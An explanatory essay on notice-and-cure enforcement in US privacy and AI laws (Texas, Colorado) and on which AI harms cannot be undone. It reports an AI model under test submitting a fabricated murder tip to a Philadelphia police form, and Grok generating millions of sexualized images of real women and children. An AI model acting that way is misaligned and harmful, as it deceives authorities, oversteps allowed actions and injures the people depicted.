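# Notice-and-cure enforcement and AI harms that cannot be undone

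## What notice-and-cure enforcement is

Under notice-and-cure enforcement, a public enforcer must first notify a company of a violation, and may not sue or fine the company if it fixes the violation in time. The fix is called the cure, and the time allowed for it is the cure period, usually 30 to 90 days from the notice. Many American states put such a rule in their consumer privacy laws, and some have since added it to laws on artificial intelligence (AI).

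How well the rule works depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose a company's privacy notice doesn't tell customers how to appeal when the company refuses to delete their data. An employee can add that line within a week, and from then on customers have what the law promised them. Now suppose a company guards its AI model poorly and a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The company can tighten its security well within 60 days, but it can't retrieve the copy, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model.

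Most of the cure letters that have become public concern text missing from privacy notices. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke obtained ten letters that New Jersey's regulators sent in 2025 under the state's privacy act, and analyzed them in *Data Privacy Law Enforcement* (2026). The letters alleged 37 violations in total. Nine letters faulted how a notice explained consumers' rights, eight faulted the appeal process, and seven faulted the list of data categories the company shared with others. One of the 37 allegations concerned data security. All ten matters ended without further action, but this is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because the state apparently releases letters only from matters it has resolved.

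### How a case proceeds

A case can start when a consumer complains to the state attorney general or a consumer protection agency. Utah's legislature expected complaints to drive enforcement of its privacy act. In about eighteen months the state received 32, one of which led to a referral for enforcement, according to the Utah Attorney General and Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *A Report Evaluating the Utah Consumer Privacy Act* (2025). Other states' attorneys general told the Utah office that most of their cases came from reading the privacy policies that companies post. Regulators can read those policies from a desk, but it is much harder to see from outside how well a company guards its model weights.

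The next step is an investigation. In Utah, the Division of Consumer Protection investigates and passes the file to the attorney general, while in Texas the attorney general does both jobs. One tool is the civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before a lawsuit is filed. Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, such a demand can cover a system's training data, known limitations and safeguards.

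If the enforcer concludes that the company has broken the law, it writes to the company and names the provisions at issue. The cure period runs from this notice, not from the violation, so a company that has been in breach for two years gets the same number of days as one that has been in breach for a week.

The company must then respond, whether by changing the practice, disputing the charge, or negotiating what would count as a sufficient fix. Bayer (2025), a mediator in Texas, sees the state's 60-day period as time for confidential negotiation before anyone sues, though he concedes that it is short for that purpose. Before the period ends, the company typically has to state in writing that it has cured the violation and will not repeat it. Breaking that statement can make the company liable. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 561 (Jackson)* (2019), California's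 2018 privacy act let consumers sue over data breaches after giving notice, and a business that kept violating the act despite its written statement faced damages for each breach of the statement.

The enforcer may go to court only if the cure fails or never comes. Utah has done this once. Its attorney general sent Snap, the company behind Snapchat, a 30-day letter in May 2025 and had sued by the start of July.

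Under notice-and-cure enforcement, a regulator must first warn a company and give it a chance to fix the violation, however serious, unless the statute makes an exception. Without such a requirement, a regulator can choose whether to warn first. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Data Privacy FAQs* explains that California's privacy agency now has this choice. The agency may give a business time to cure, and in deciding how much, it may consider whether the business meant to break the law and what the business did to fix the problem before the agency contacted it.

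Statutes also differ on whether a cured violation still counts as a violation. Under California's original wording, preserved in Section 1798.155 of the California Civil Code (2021), a business was in violation "if it fails to cure" within 30 days of notice. The Senate committee concluded that there was essentially no violation until 30 days had passed without a cure. Under the Texas wording, a company that cures has still broken the law, but the attorney general can no longer sue over it.

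### Some legal vocabulary

A civil penalty is money that a lawbreaker owes to the state without a criminal conviction, such as a parking fine. California's 2018 act set penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, as when a judge orders a bar to turn its music off at midnight. If a rule forbids the enforcer to bring any action during the cure period, the state can neither seek a penalty nor ask a court to stop the conduct during that time.

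A private right of action is a statutory right of private persons to sue over a violation. A tenant has one if she can take her landlord to court for keeping the deposit. A safe harbor protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets stated conditions. For example, a shopkeeper who asks for an identity card before selling beer escapes punishment if the card turns out to be a good forgery. The shopkeeper earns that protection before the sale, whereas a right to cure protects a company for what it does after the enforcer has caught it.

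Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else, as when a driver looks at her phone and hits a cyclist. Strict liability is liability for causing harm, whether or not the defendant was careless. For example, the owner of a tiger that mauls someone must pay damages even if the fence was sound.

Lawyers also distinguish rules that act before harm, such as driving tests, from rules that act after it, such as liability for damages after a crash. Notice-and-cure enforcement can act before or after harm, depending on when the enforcer learns of the violation. A cure letter may well prevent a theft if an inspector finds the weak lock before a thief does. If the inspector learns about the lock because of a theft, the letter can only protect what wasn't stolen.

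### From sales contracts to AI laws

An early form of the right to cure belonged to sellers. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law of sales that Washington, D.C. adopted in 1963, a seller who delivers the wrong goods may notify the buyer and deliver the right ones before the contract's deadline. A successful cure leaves the buyer with what he paid for. The seller sometimes gets time beyond the deadline, but only if he had reasonable grounds to think the buyer would accept the goods first delivered. The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with the statute, lists no earlier uniform provision and explains the extra time as a guard against injustice from a "surprise rejection". It gives precision parts and chemicals for use in manufacture as examples of sales that may call for strict compliance.

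California brought the idea into consumer protection with its Consumers Legal Remedies Act, which took effect in 1971. Under section 1782 of the California Civil Code, a consumer who wants damages for a deceptive sale must write to the seller, demand that it repair, replace or otherwise correct the goods, and wait 30 days. In *Outboard Marine Corp. v. Superior Court*, the California Court of Appeal said the purpose was to give the seller a chance to correct the defect and to settle disputes before anyone sued. The buyers in that case alleged that an off-road vehicle could roll over forward on a downhill slope and had defective brakes. The lead plaintiff had sent his letter several months after filing suit. The court applied the notice rule strictly, and his damages claim under the act survived only because the manufacturer had waived its objection.

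This older law protected buyers in two ways. A seller that wanted to block a class action for damages had to make a reasonable effort to find the other buyers in the same position and offer them the remedy too. A consumer could also seek an injunction without advance notice, and so could ask a court to stop the deception immediately instead of waiting out the 30 days required for damages.

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave businesses a right to cure when the attorney general enforced the act. Consumers Union, which had supported the ballot initiative behind the act, complained in Consumer Reports' *Letter to California Lawmakers on Consumer Privacy Act* that this right departed from the initiative's text. Lawyers soon compared the provision with the older Legal Remedies Act, as Skadden (2019) did. Both involve a notice and 30 days to cure, though the similarity does not prove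 that the drafters copied the older statute. In a sale, and under the Legal Remedies Act, curing meant giving the injured person a remedy. Under the privacy act, the business owed its cure to the state, and the provision on the attorney general's suits did not require the cure to benefit any consumer.

Other states followed. The Network Advertising Initiative's *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* covered the four state privacy laws then in operation, three of which had cure periods. Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025) describes the periods as a way to give businesses time to understand new requirements, which is why several states let them expire after a while. AI laws then adopted cure periods too. The Texas act, in force since January 2026, has a 60-day cure period. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes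 effect in 2027, also allows 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill before Congress, would require written notice and 45 days before any enforcement action, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The mechanism is mainly American, but similar ones exist elsewhere. When a high-risk AI system lacks a required marking or technical document, European authorities set the provider a deadline and restrict or recall the system if the fault persists, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*, a summary of that part of the EU's AI Act. For systems that present a risk, the deadline is at most 15 working days under the European Commission's *Article 79*, and the authority can require withdrawal or recall within that time. These orders concern a product and can lead to its removal from the market.

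South Korea comes closer to the American model. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a business that breaks the AI Basic Act's rules on high-impact AI can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but only if it then ignores a formal corrective order. The ministry in charge is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency.

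### The question, and three complaints

Once a legislature has decided what AI companies must or must not do, the question is whether the enforcer should still have to warn and wait when a violation causes irreversible harm. Harm is irreversible if no later act of the violator or the state can undo it, even if money can partly compensate for it. Whether governments should regulate AI at all, and which duties they should impose, are separate disputes. Someone who wants very few AI rules may still want those few enforced without a warning period, and a keen regulator may be content for paperwork errors to be resolved with a warning letter.

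Critics of cure periods tend to raise several objections at once. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that the SECURE Data Act would stop enforcers from acting for 45 days and would spare a company that "fixed" its violations in that time "even though the damage is already done" (Fitzgerald, *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*). She was speaking of privacy, but critics could say the same of AI. Her objections to the delay and to sparing the company are separate, and attorneys general have raised a third.

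One problem is delay. In Utah, an attorney general who learns of a suspect company must refer the matter to the Division of Consumer Protection, wait for its return, and then send a 30-day cure letter. The Utah Attorney General and Utah Division of Consumer Protection point out that the office must do this even when the company has already ignored cure letters from states with similar laws. They propose that another state's letter should count once 45 days pass without a cure. Delay matters most where harm accumulates daily, as with an app that keeps producing fake nude images of real people. It matters much less once model weights have been stolen, because the thief already has the copy whether the suit comes on day 1 or day 61.

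A free first violation may also weaken companies' ex ante incentive, which is their reason to take care before anything has gone wrong. Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, made this argument in 2019 when he sponsored a bill to repeal his state's cure right, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra, Senator Jackson Introduce Legislation* (2019) called a "free pass". He wrote that some companies might ignore the law as a business decision, reckoning that his office would probably not catch them and that they could cure if it did. Advertising associations answered that a cure period gets businesses to adjust their practices quickly. They may be right, but they were describing what companies do after receiving a notice, and Becerra's concern was what companies do before then. Cutting the period from 60 days to ten would ease the complaint about delay but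 do little to address his.

The remaining complaint is that the law treats irreparable harm as though the company had repaired it. This can happen even when the company was fairly careful and the regulator was fast. Fitzgerald's example was Texas's suit against the insurer Allstate, which the state accuses of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. A company in that position could stop selling the data within 45 days, but the buyers would still have it. A legislature could answer this complaint by withholding cure periods where a fix cannot undo the harm and keeping them for violations such as a missing line in a privacy notice.

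## Which AI harms cannot be undone

Suppose a hospital clerk emails a patient's psychiatric file to the wrong address. The hospital can always change how its staff send files and compensate the patient with money. It can also try to retrieve the file and restore the patient to the position she was in before. But retrieving the file depends on whether the stranger who received the email agrees to delete it. If he has already shown the file to the patient's employer, deleting it won't restore her position, because the employer will still know what it said.

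A harm is fully irreversible when nobody can retrieve what got out or return the victim to her earlier position, and partly irreversible when somebody can do some of this. Stopping the conduct protects only people the harm hasn't reached yet, so it doesn't reverse harm already done. Paying damages doesn't reverse it either, just as compensation for a lost leg doesn't restore the leg.

The harm from a data theft can sometimes be repaired without recovering the data. When thieves steal card numbers, the bank can cancel the cards and refund the charges, so its customers lose little more than a few hours. This works because the bank can make a card number useless to the thieves, but nobody can do that with information about a person's face or medical history.

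Some harms are harder to undo than others. A file in one known inbox is fairly easy to get back, but after a week on a public website it may be in hundreds of places that nobody can list. Many harms can be undone on the first day but not on the sixtieth. Irreversible harms are not always severe, and some, such as revealing how a film ends, are too minor to need legislation.

### Leaked weights

A company whose model weights leak still has the original, but every copy works exactly as well. To undo the leak, the company would have to find and delete every copy that anyone else has.

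Meta could not undo the leak of its language model LLaMA in March 2023. A month earlier, it had given researchers access to the model, approving applicants case by case. Someone then posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and the model was soon available through several torrents. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file between their computers, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down. Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, over a tool that downloaded the model's weights. Such notices work on companies with legal departments, but they don't remove copies from people's own computers. Anyone with a copy can run the model without an internet connection, so Meta couldn't switch it off remotely either.

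The French company Mistral had a smaller leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an older model. He suggested that the person who posted it credit Mistral, and didn't demand its removal. Neither leak seems to have involved a break-in, so better defenses against outside hackers might not have prevented them.

Both leaks were irreversible, but neither seems to have been very harmful. LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and in July 2023 Meta published its successor for anyone to download. A leaked model that could break into company networks would be just as hard to recall and far more dangerous.

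Some leaks might be easier to contain. If the police arrest an insider within an hour and seize his laptop, they may have the only copy, though the company would have to take his word that there wasn't a second one. The danger from a leak can also fade as newer models overtake the stolen one and software makers fix the flaws it was good at finding. The company can't count on either within a cure period.

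### Released capabilities

A company can also give a capability away on purpose, by releasing an open-weight model. The company cannot then withdraw or change copies that people have already downloaded, or block anyone from using them, and anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards. If a model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can block a single customer, change the model's behavior for all customers, or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with its two most advanced models in June 2026 when the Commerce Department forced it to.

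In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. By then people had downloaded copies, which they put back online, according to the news site 404 Media. If the law had required that test, a regulator could have sent Microsoft a cure letter, and Microsoft could probably have run the test within days. But the public would already have had the model, whatever the result.

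Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't undo everything either, because customers keep whatever it has already written for them, including any working attack code. Permanence also has a benefit, since a university that builds its research on downloaded weights needn't worry that the developer will later change or withdraw the model.

Knowledge can be harder still to take back, because there is no file to delete. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They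 do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

Neither company was responding to a charge of breaking the law, but their decision to withhold their methods shows how a developer can keep its options open. The companies can still publish the methods in a few years, once most systems have moved to the new standards. If they had published in December and regretted it in January, they could not have undone it. Their control is still limited, because everyone else learned from the announcement that there was something to find and, as the companies pointed out, there are research labs outside the United States.

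Switching to new encryption standards protects only what people send afterward. An eavesdropper may record encrypted messages today and learn to break the encryption later, and upgrading can't protect the messages already recorded.

### Images that spread

Leaked weights and published methods create a risk that someone will do harm later, while a fake sexual image of a real person starts harming that person as soon as someone posts it.

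Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. X users can ask Grok's account to alter a photo, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress real women and children in photos or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

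Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to analyze 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualized imagery of women.

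The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, got a higher number partly because it also counted men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about eleven days and classed 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made 4.6 million images in that time, so at the same rate about 3 million of them would be sexualized.

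The Center's best-known figure, more than 23,000 sexualized images of children, rests on 101 images in the sample. Because that count is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center also didn't look at the original photos or the users' requests, or determine who had consented. Its estimate of 3 million sexualized images may therefore include pictures that adults made of themselves. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, found people in minimal attire in 53 percent and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2 percent. The studies used different definitions, but all describe a very large number of images produced within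 days.

X acted fairly quickly, but not quickly enough. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3 Grok's account had promised to urgently fix "lapses in safeguards". On January 8 X limited image creation through the account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On January 14 X restricted the feature further, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X said it would no longer let anyone prompt the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

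If an American state with a 60-day cure period had sent X a notice on New Year's Day, the January 14 restrictions would have stopped at least the public part of the conduct with more than six weeks to spare. But most of the images in these estimates already existed by January 14. On January 5, one woman had posted "Immediately delete this" about a sexualized image of herself. Even instant deletion could not have undone the views or removed the copies people had already saved.

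The British regulator Ofcom, which is not bound by an American-style cure rule, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. Three days later, after X announced its fix, Ofcom (2026) called this a welcome development but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. Under a rule like Texas's, a fix that met the statute's conditions would have ended the state's power to sue.

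But Ofcom hasn't acted quickly. In mid-October it was still deciding whether X had broken its duties on illegal content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cited a Reuters report that Grok was still making sexualized images of people even when users wrote that those people had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) had reported that explicit images were still on the Grok platform. The European Commission's investigation also had no outcome by December 3, when Vergnolle (2026) called for vigorous enforcement of existing rules in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect that week. Abolishing a cure period would therefore not necessarily bring quick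 enforcement.

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for handling these requests, so the removal duty came too late for the women and children in the January images.

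The act would have covered only some of those images anyway, because it defines an intimate image mainly by nudity and sexual conduct, which generally excludes a picture of a woman in a bikini. The victim must also find the image and write to each platform that hosts it. A cropped or recolored copy may not count as identical, and platforms cannot remove a copy saved on a private phone.

Removing an image also does not stop the conduct that produced it. The Center estimated that Grok made 190 sexualized images a minute. At that rate, it would have made about 550,000 more in the 48 hours that a platform spent handling a single removal request. Removal still helps the woman who requests it, because more people see and save the image each day it stays up, but it does not undo the harm that has already happened.

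### Harder cases

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a nurse's mortgage application. If the bank corrects the error within a week and she buys the house she wanted, it has undone nearly all of the harm. If the correction takes two months, the seller may have found another buyer. The bank can offer her the same loan and pay for the extra rent, but it can't give her that house. A harm that was reversible when the regulator sent its notice can therefore become partly irreversible during a 60-day cure period, even if the bank meets every deadline. The bank may also have rejected other applicants because of the same error, and correcting the system won't help them unless the bank finds them and reviews their applications again.

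Death is the clearest case of irreversible harm. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in a chatbot. The parties in such cases can disagree about whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

These cases are hard because the violation may be easy to fix even when the harm cannot be undone. Suppose a law requires a chatbot to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and a company that neglected to build this feature could add it within days. If nobody has been harmed, adding it is a complete cure. If someone has died because the feature was missing, the same fix would not help that person. Because a cure period applies to the violation rather than the harm, a legislature that wants to treat irreversible harm differently has to ask what harm each kind of violation can lead to, including violations that seem merely procedural.

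X's risk reports are an example. EU law requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual reports X had published under this duty mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." She argues that X should have included Grok, but the Commission hasn't ruled on this. If she is right, the violation was an omission from a document, and a regulator reading the reports in 2025 might have been satisfied if X had corrected it. Making that correction then might have led X to add safeguards before the images appeared.

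In the next case, the harm was trivial but detection was slow. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as though it were someone who might know about a killing, and submitted it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of the tip from Anthropic in early October. They found that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

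The fake murder tip did almost no harm, and that harm was reversible because the police could disregard the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases the company had identified, which included submitting sensitive forms on real websites, had minimal real-world impact. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip. The criticism was fair, because if a spam filter had not kept the tip from reaching a detective, the police might have spent those weeks investigating an innocent person or neglecting a better lead. A company can only reverse a mistake it knows about, and here the discovery took longer than a 60-day cure period, which would not yet have begun.

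### When waiting has value

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wild land now or preserve it for the time being. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) independently reached a similar result. If you leave a forest standing this year, you can still cut it down next year, when you may know more about what it is worth, but if you cut it down now, you can't use what you learn later. Waiting therefore has a value, called option value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves this value out.

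Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose publication brings society $10 million in benefits in each of two years, but there is a 20 percent chance the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, and the weights are public by the second year, misuse in that year costs $70 million. Tests will show whether the model is dangerous before the second year begins.

| The developer's choice | Result if the model is safe (80%) | Result if it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
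|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then publish only if the tests show it is safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Host the model for a year, then publish only if it is safe | 16 | 6 | 14 |

Waiting for the tests is worth 8, compared with 6 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. A developer who compares only the last two options would publish now. Waiting is worth more because the developer can act on the test results, giving up a year of benefits but avoiding the bad outcome entirely. If no tests were coming, publishing in the second year would be worth −4 on average, so the developer would never do it, and waiting would be worth 0.

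The last row assumes that hosting the model brings benefits of 6 and causes no harm in the first year. Hosting does better than waiting because the developer gets some benefit while it learns and can still withdraw the model. The best choice here is to begin with a reversible step, which needn't mean doing nothing.

Whether option value favors waiting depends on who is waiting. A developer that delays publication keeps its options open, but when a cure period makes a regulator wait while harm accumulates, the victims lose theirs. A regulator that suspends an app for two weeks can lift the order if it turns out to be wrong, so in such cases option value is a reason to let regulators act early.

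### What delay costs

Delay can do permanent damage too. If a hospital would have used the model in the example to find tumors, some patients whose tumors it would have found may die during the year of testing. If such uses raised the first-year benefits of publishing from 10 to more than 12, publishing immediately would be better than waiting for the tests, though hosting might still be better than both. Waiting also helps less if someone else will take the irreversible step anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

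The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in one direction. A person who spends an afternoon in a traffic jam never gets that time back. If this were enough to justify special caution, it would justify caution about everything, including precautions themselves, since the money a company spends on complying with a rule may also be gone for good.

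Sunstein distinguishes two reasons for treating a loss as special. One is option value, which he thinks fits climate change best. The other is that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, differ in kind from anything that could replace them. The spread of a sexual image of a child across the internet is a loss of this second kind. A court may award the family a large sum, and the family may need it, but hardly anyone would say that the payment makes up for what happened. Stolen weights fit option value better, because the developer and the public mainly lose the ability to decide later who may use the model.

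In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposes that when regulators don't yet know how likely or how large an irreversible harm would be, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. The amount depends on the size of the possible harm, what they expect to learn, and what the precaution costs, including any irreversible costs.

A plaintiff who asks an American court for an injunction before trial usually has to show that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money would not adequately remedy. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court observed that money can seldom adequately remedy environmental injury, which is often permanent. But it refused to presume irreparable harm in every environmental case, and it weighed the injury that a halt would do to the oil companies, which had already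 spent large sums on exploration. A judge asked to suspend an image generator for two weeks could similarly weigh the company's lost revenue, part of which it might recover later, against the irreversible harm that the people in the photos would suffer in those two weeks if it kept running.

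## What counts as a cure in AI law

A legislature that gives a company 60 days to cure a violation has to decide what counts as a cure. Suppose a pipe in an upstairs apartment leaks into the apartment below. The upstairs owner can turn off the water to stop the leak, repair his neighbor's ceiling to undo most of the damage, or replace the old pipe so that it doesn't leak again next winter. People might call any of these a cure.

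A cure could mean only ending the conduct, or also repairing its effects. The difference rarely matters for a missing line in a privacy notice, but it can decide a case about irreversible harm. If ending the conduct is enough, a company can cure a violation that caused permanent harm as easily as one that caused none. If the company must also repair the effects, it can't cure a violation that caused permanent harm, and the cure period doesn't protect it from a lawsuit.

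Texas and Colorado have the two main state AI laws with cure periods, and neither legislature defined "cure" in its cure provision.

### Texas

The Texas act bans a few uses of AI, and most of the bans depend on what the company intended. For example, a company may not deploy a system intended to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also may not develop or distribute a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes.

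Under the text the Texas Legislature passed, the attorney general must notify the company in writing and may not sue before the 60th day after the notice. The attorney general may not sue at all if, before that day, the company cures the violation named in the notice and states in writing that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has changed its internal policies as needed to reasonably prevent further violations.

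Texas therefore requires a company to take steps to prevent a repeat, as well as to cure the violation. But the statement doesn't have to say that the company has compensated the people harmed, told them what happened, or tried to retrieve anything.

The act makes no exception for emergencies. Its waiting rule covers any action, so the attorney general must wait 60 days before seeking an injunction or a penalty.

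A company that doesn't cure owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the court considers curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers "uncurable". If a violation continues, the penalty is $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The smallest penalty for an uncurable violation is more than six times the largest for a curable one, so the legislature evidently regarded uncurable violations as much worse, but it didn't define "uncurable".

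If curing a violation only means stopping it and preventing a repeat, hardly any violation is uncurable, because a company can nearly always shut down its product. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a term in a statute with no effect, so the state could argue that a violation is uncurable when the company can't repair what it did. The company could reply that the written statement concerns only its own conduct and policies, and that "uncurable" might therefore be limited to cases where it can't even stop, such as when it has published an illegal system for anyone to download. The state's reading better explains the large difference in penalties, but a company could reasonably rely on its own reading until a court rejects it.

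Violations that are already over cause a similar problem. The attorney general must send a notice even if the company has already stopped breaking the law. Suppose a company ran an illegal system for one week in March, shut it down, and received a notice in June. The act supports both the argument that the company has already cured the violation and owes nothing, and the argument that a violation that is over cannot be cured, in which case the company owes at least $80,000.

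The court does not decide whether a violation was curable until it sets the penalty, after the cure period has ended. So the attorney general must wait 60 days even if everyone involved agrees that no cure is possible.

A successful cure also protects the company's licenses. A state agency that licenses the company can suspend or revoke the license, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, only after the company has been found to have violated the act and the attorney general has recommended action. The attorney general can't sue after a cure, so there will be no such finding. If the company's written statement turns out to be false, each breach carries a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, the same as for a curable violation that the company ignored.

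### Colorado

Colorado's act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, replaced a broader 2024 law that had never taken effect. A lawsuit by xAI could have delayed the new act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave January 1, 2027 as the starting date.

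The act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. Companies that use such systems must tell people about them and explain unfavorable decisions within 30 days. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, request a human review of the decision.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, the attorney general must send a notice of violation before suing "if a cure is deemed possible by the attorney general". The company then has 60 days from receiving the notice to cure. If the attorney general thinks no cure is possible, the state can sue immediately. The state can also skip the cure period by showing that the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This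 wording is the same in the bill as introduced and in the final text sent to the governor.

For irreversible harm, the most important difference from Texas is that Colorado's attorney general decides before sending any notice whether a cure is possible, so the state can act while some of the harm can still be prevented. In Texas, a court decides this after the 60-day cure period ends.

Colorado's attorney general also has wide discretion over whether a violation can be cured. The attorney general must be able to demonstrate a knowing or repeated violation to rely on one, but only has to "deem" a cure impossible to skip the notice on that ground. A company that disagreed could raise the point in court, though it would have to argue against wording that leaves the judgment to the attorney general. An attorney general who favors businesses could use the same discretion to offer 60 days in every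 case, including one where a family has already lost its home. Colorado doesn't require a written statement, documents or policy changes either, though the attorney general could presumably insist on them before accepting a cure.

The Colorado attorney general could settle some of this through rules. The office must adopt rules on parts of the act by January 1, 2027, and may adopt rules on the rest (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). But the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), contains no guidance on when a cure is possible.

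The draft did consider irreversibility in deciding when a person is entitled to human review. Whether a company can reverse the decision is one of seven factors in judging whether a review is commercially reasonable. If the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. In one of its examples, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its system's data on rental violations didn't show that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The tenant can ask for a human review. The company must complete it within 45 days and, where possible, put its decision on hold in the meantime.

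A hold like this may let the tenant stay in their home until someone has checked the decision. The cure rule has no such hold, so the company can leave its decision in place for all 60 days. The department could apply the same test to cures by presuming that a violation cannot be cured once it has caused a severe and irreversible loss.

Businesses have asked the department to move in the other direction. On October 6 it issued a revised draft, with a letter stating that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that such a statement wouldn't bind the attorney general later. Its response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), asked for later compliance dates. If the department couldn't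 grant them, the Chamber wanted the rules to include a notice-and-cure mechanism to clarify that "knowing" and "repeated" violations mean systemic or uncorrected ones, not isolated errors.

The Chamber has a point about isolated errors, since a small landlord who misreads a new form twice isn't really defying the law. But if "knowing" came to mean "uncorrected", a company that deliberately broke the law could argue that its violation wasn't knowing until it had ignored a warning, and the exception would do little about deliberate violations, where it matters most.

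According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the state's cure rule applies only to actions that the attorney general begins before January 1, 2030. After that, the attorney general may still warn companies but won't have to.

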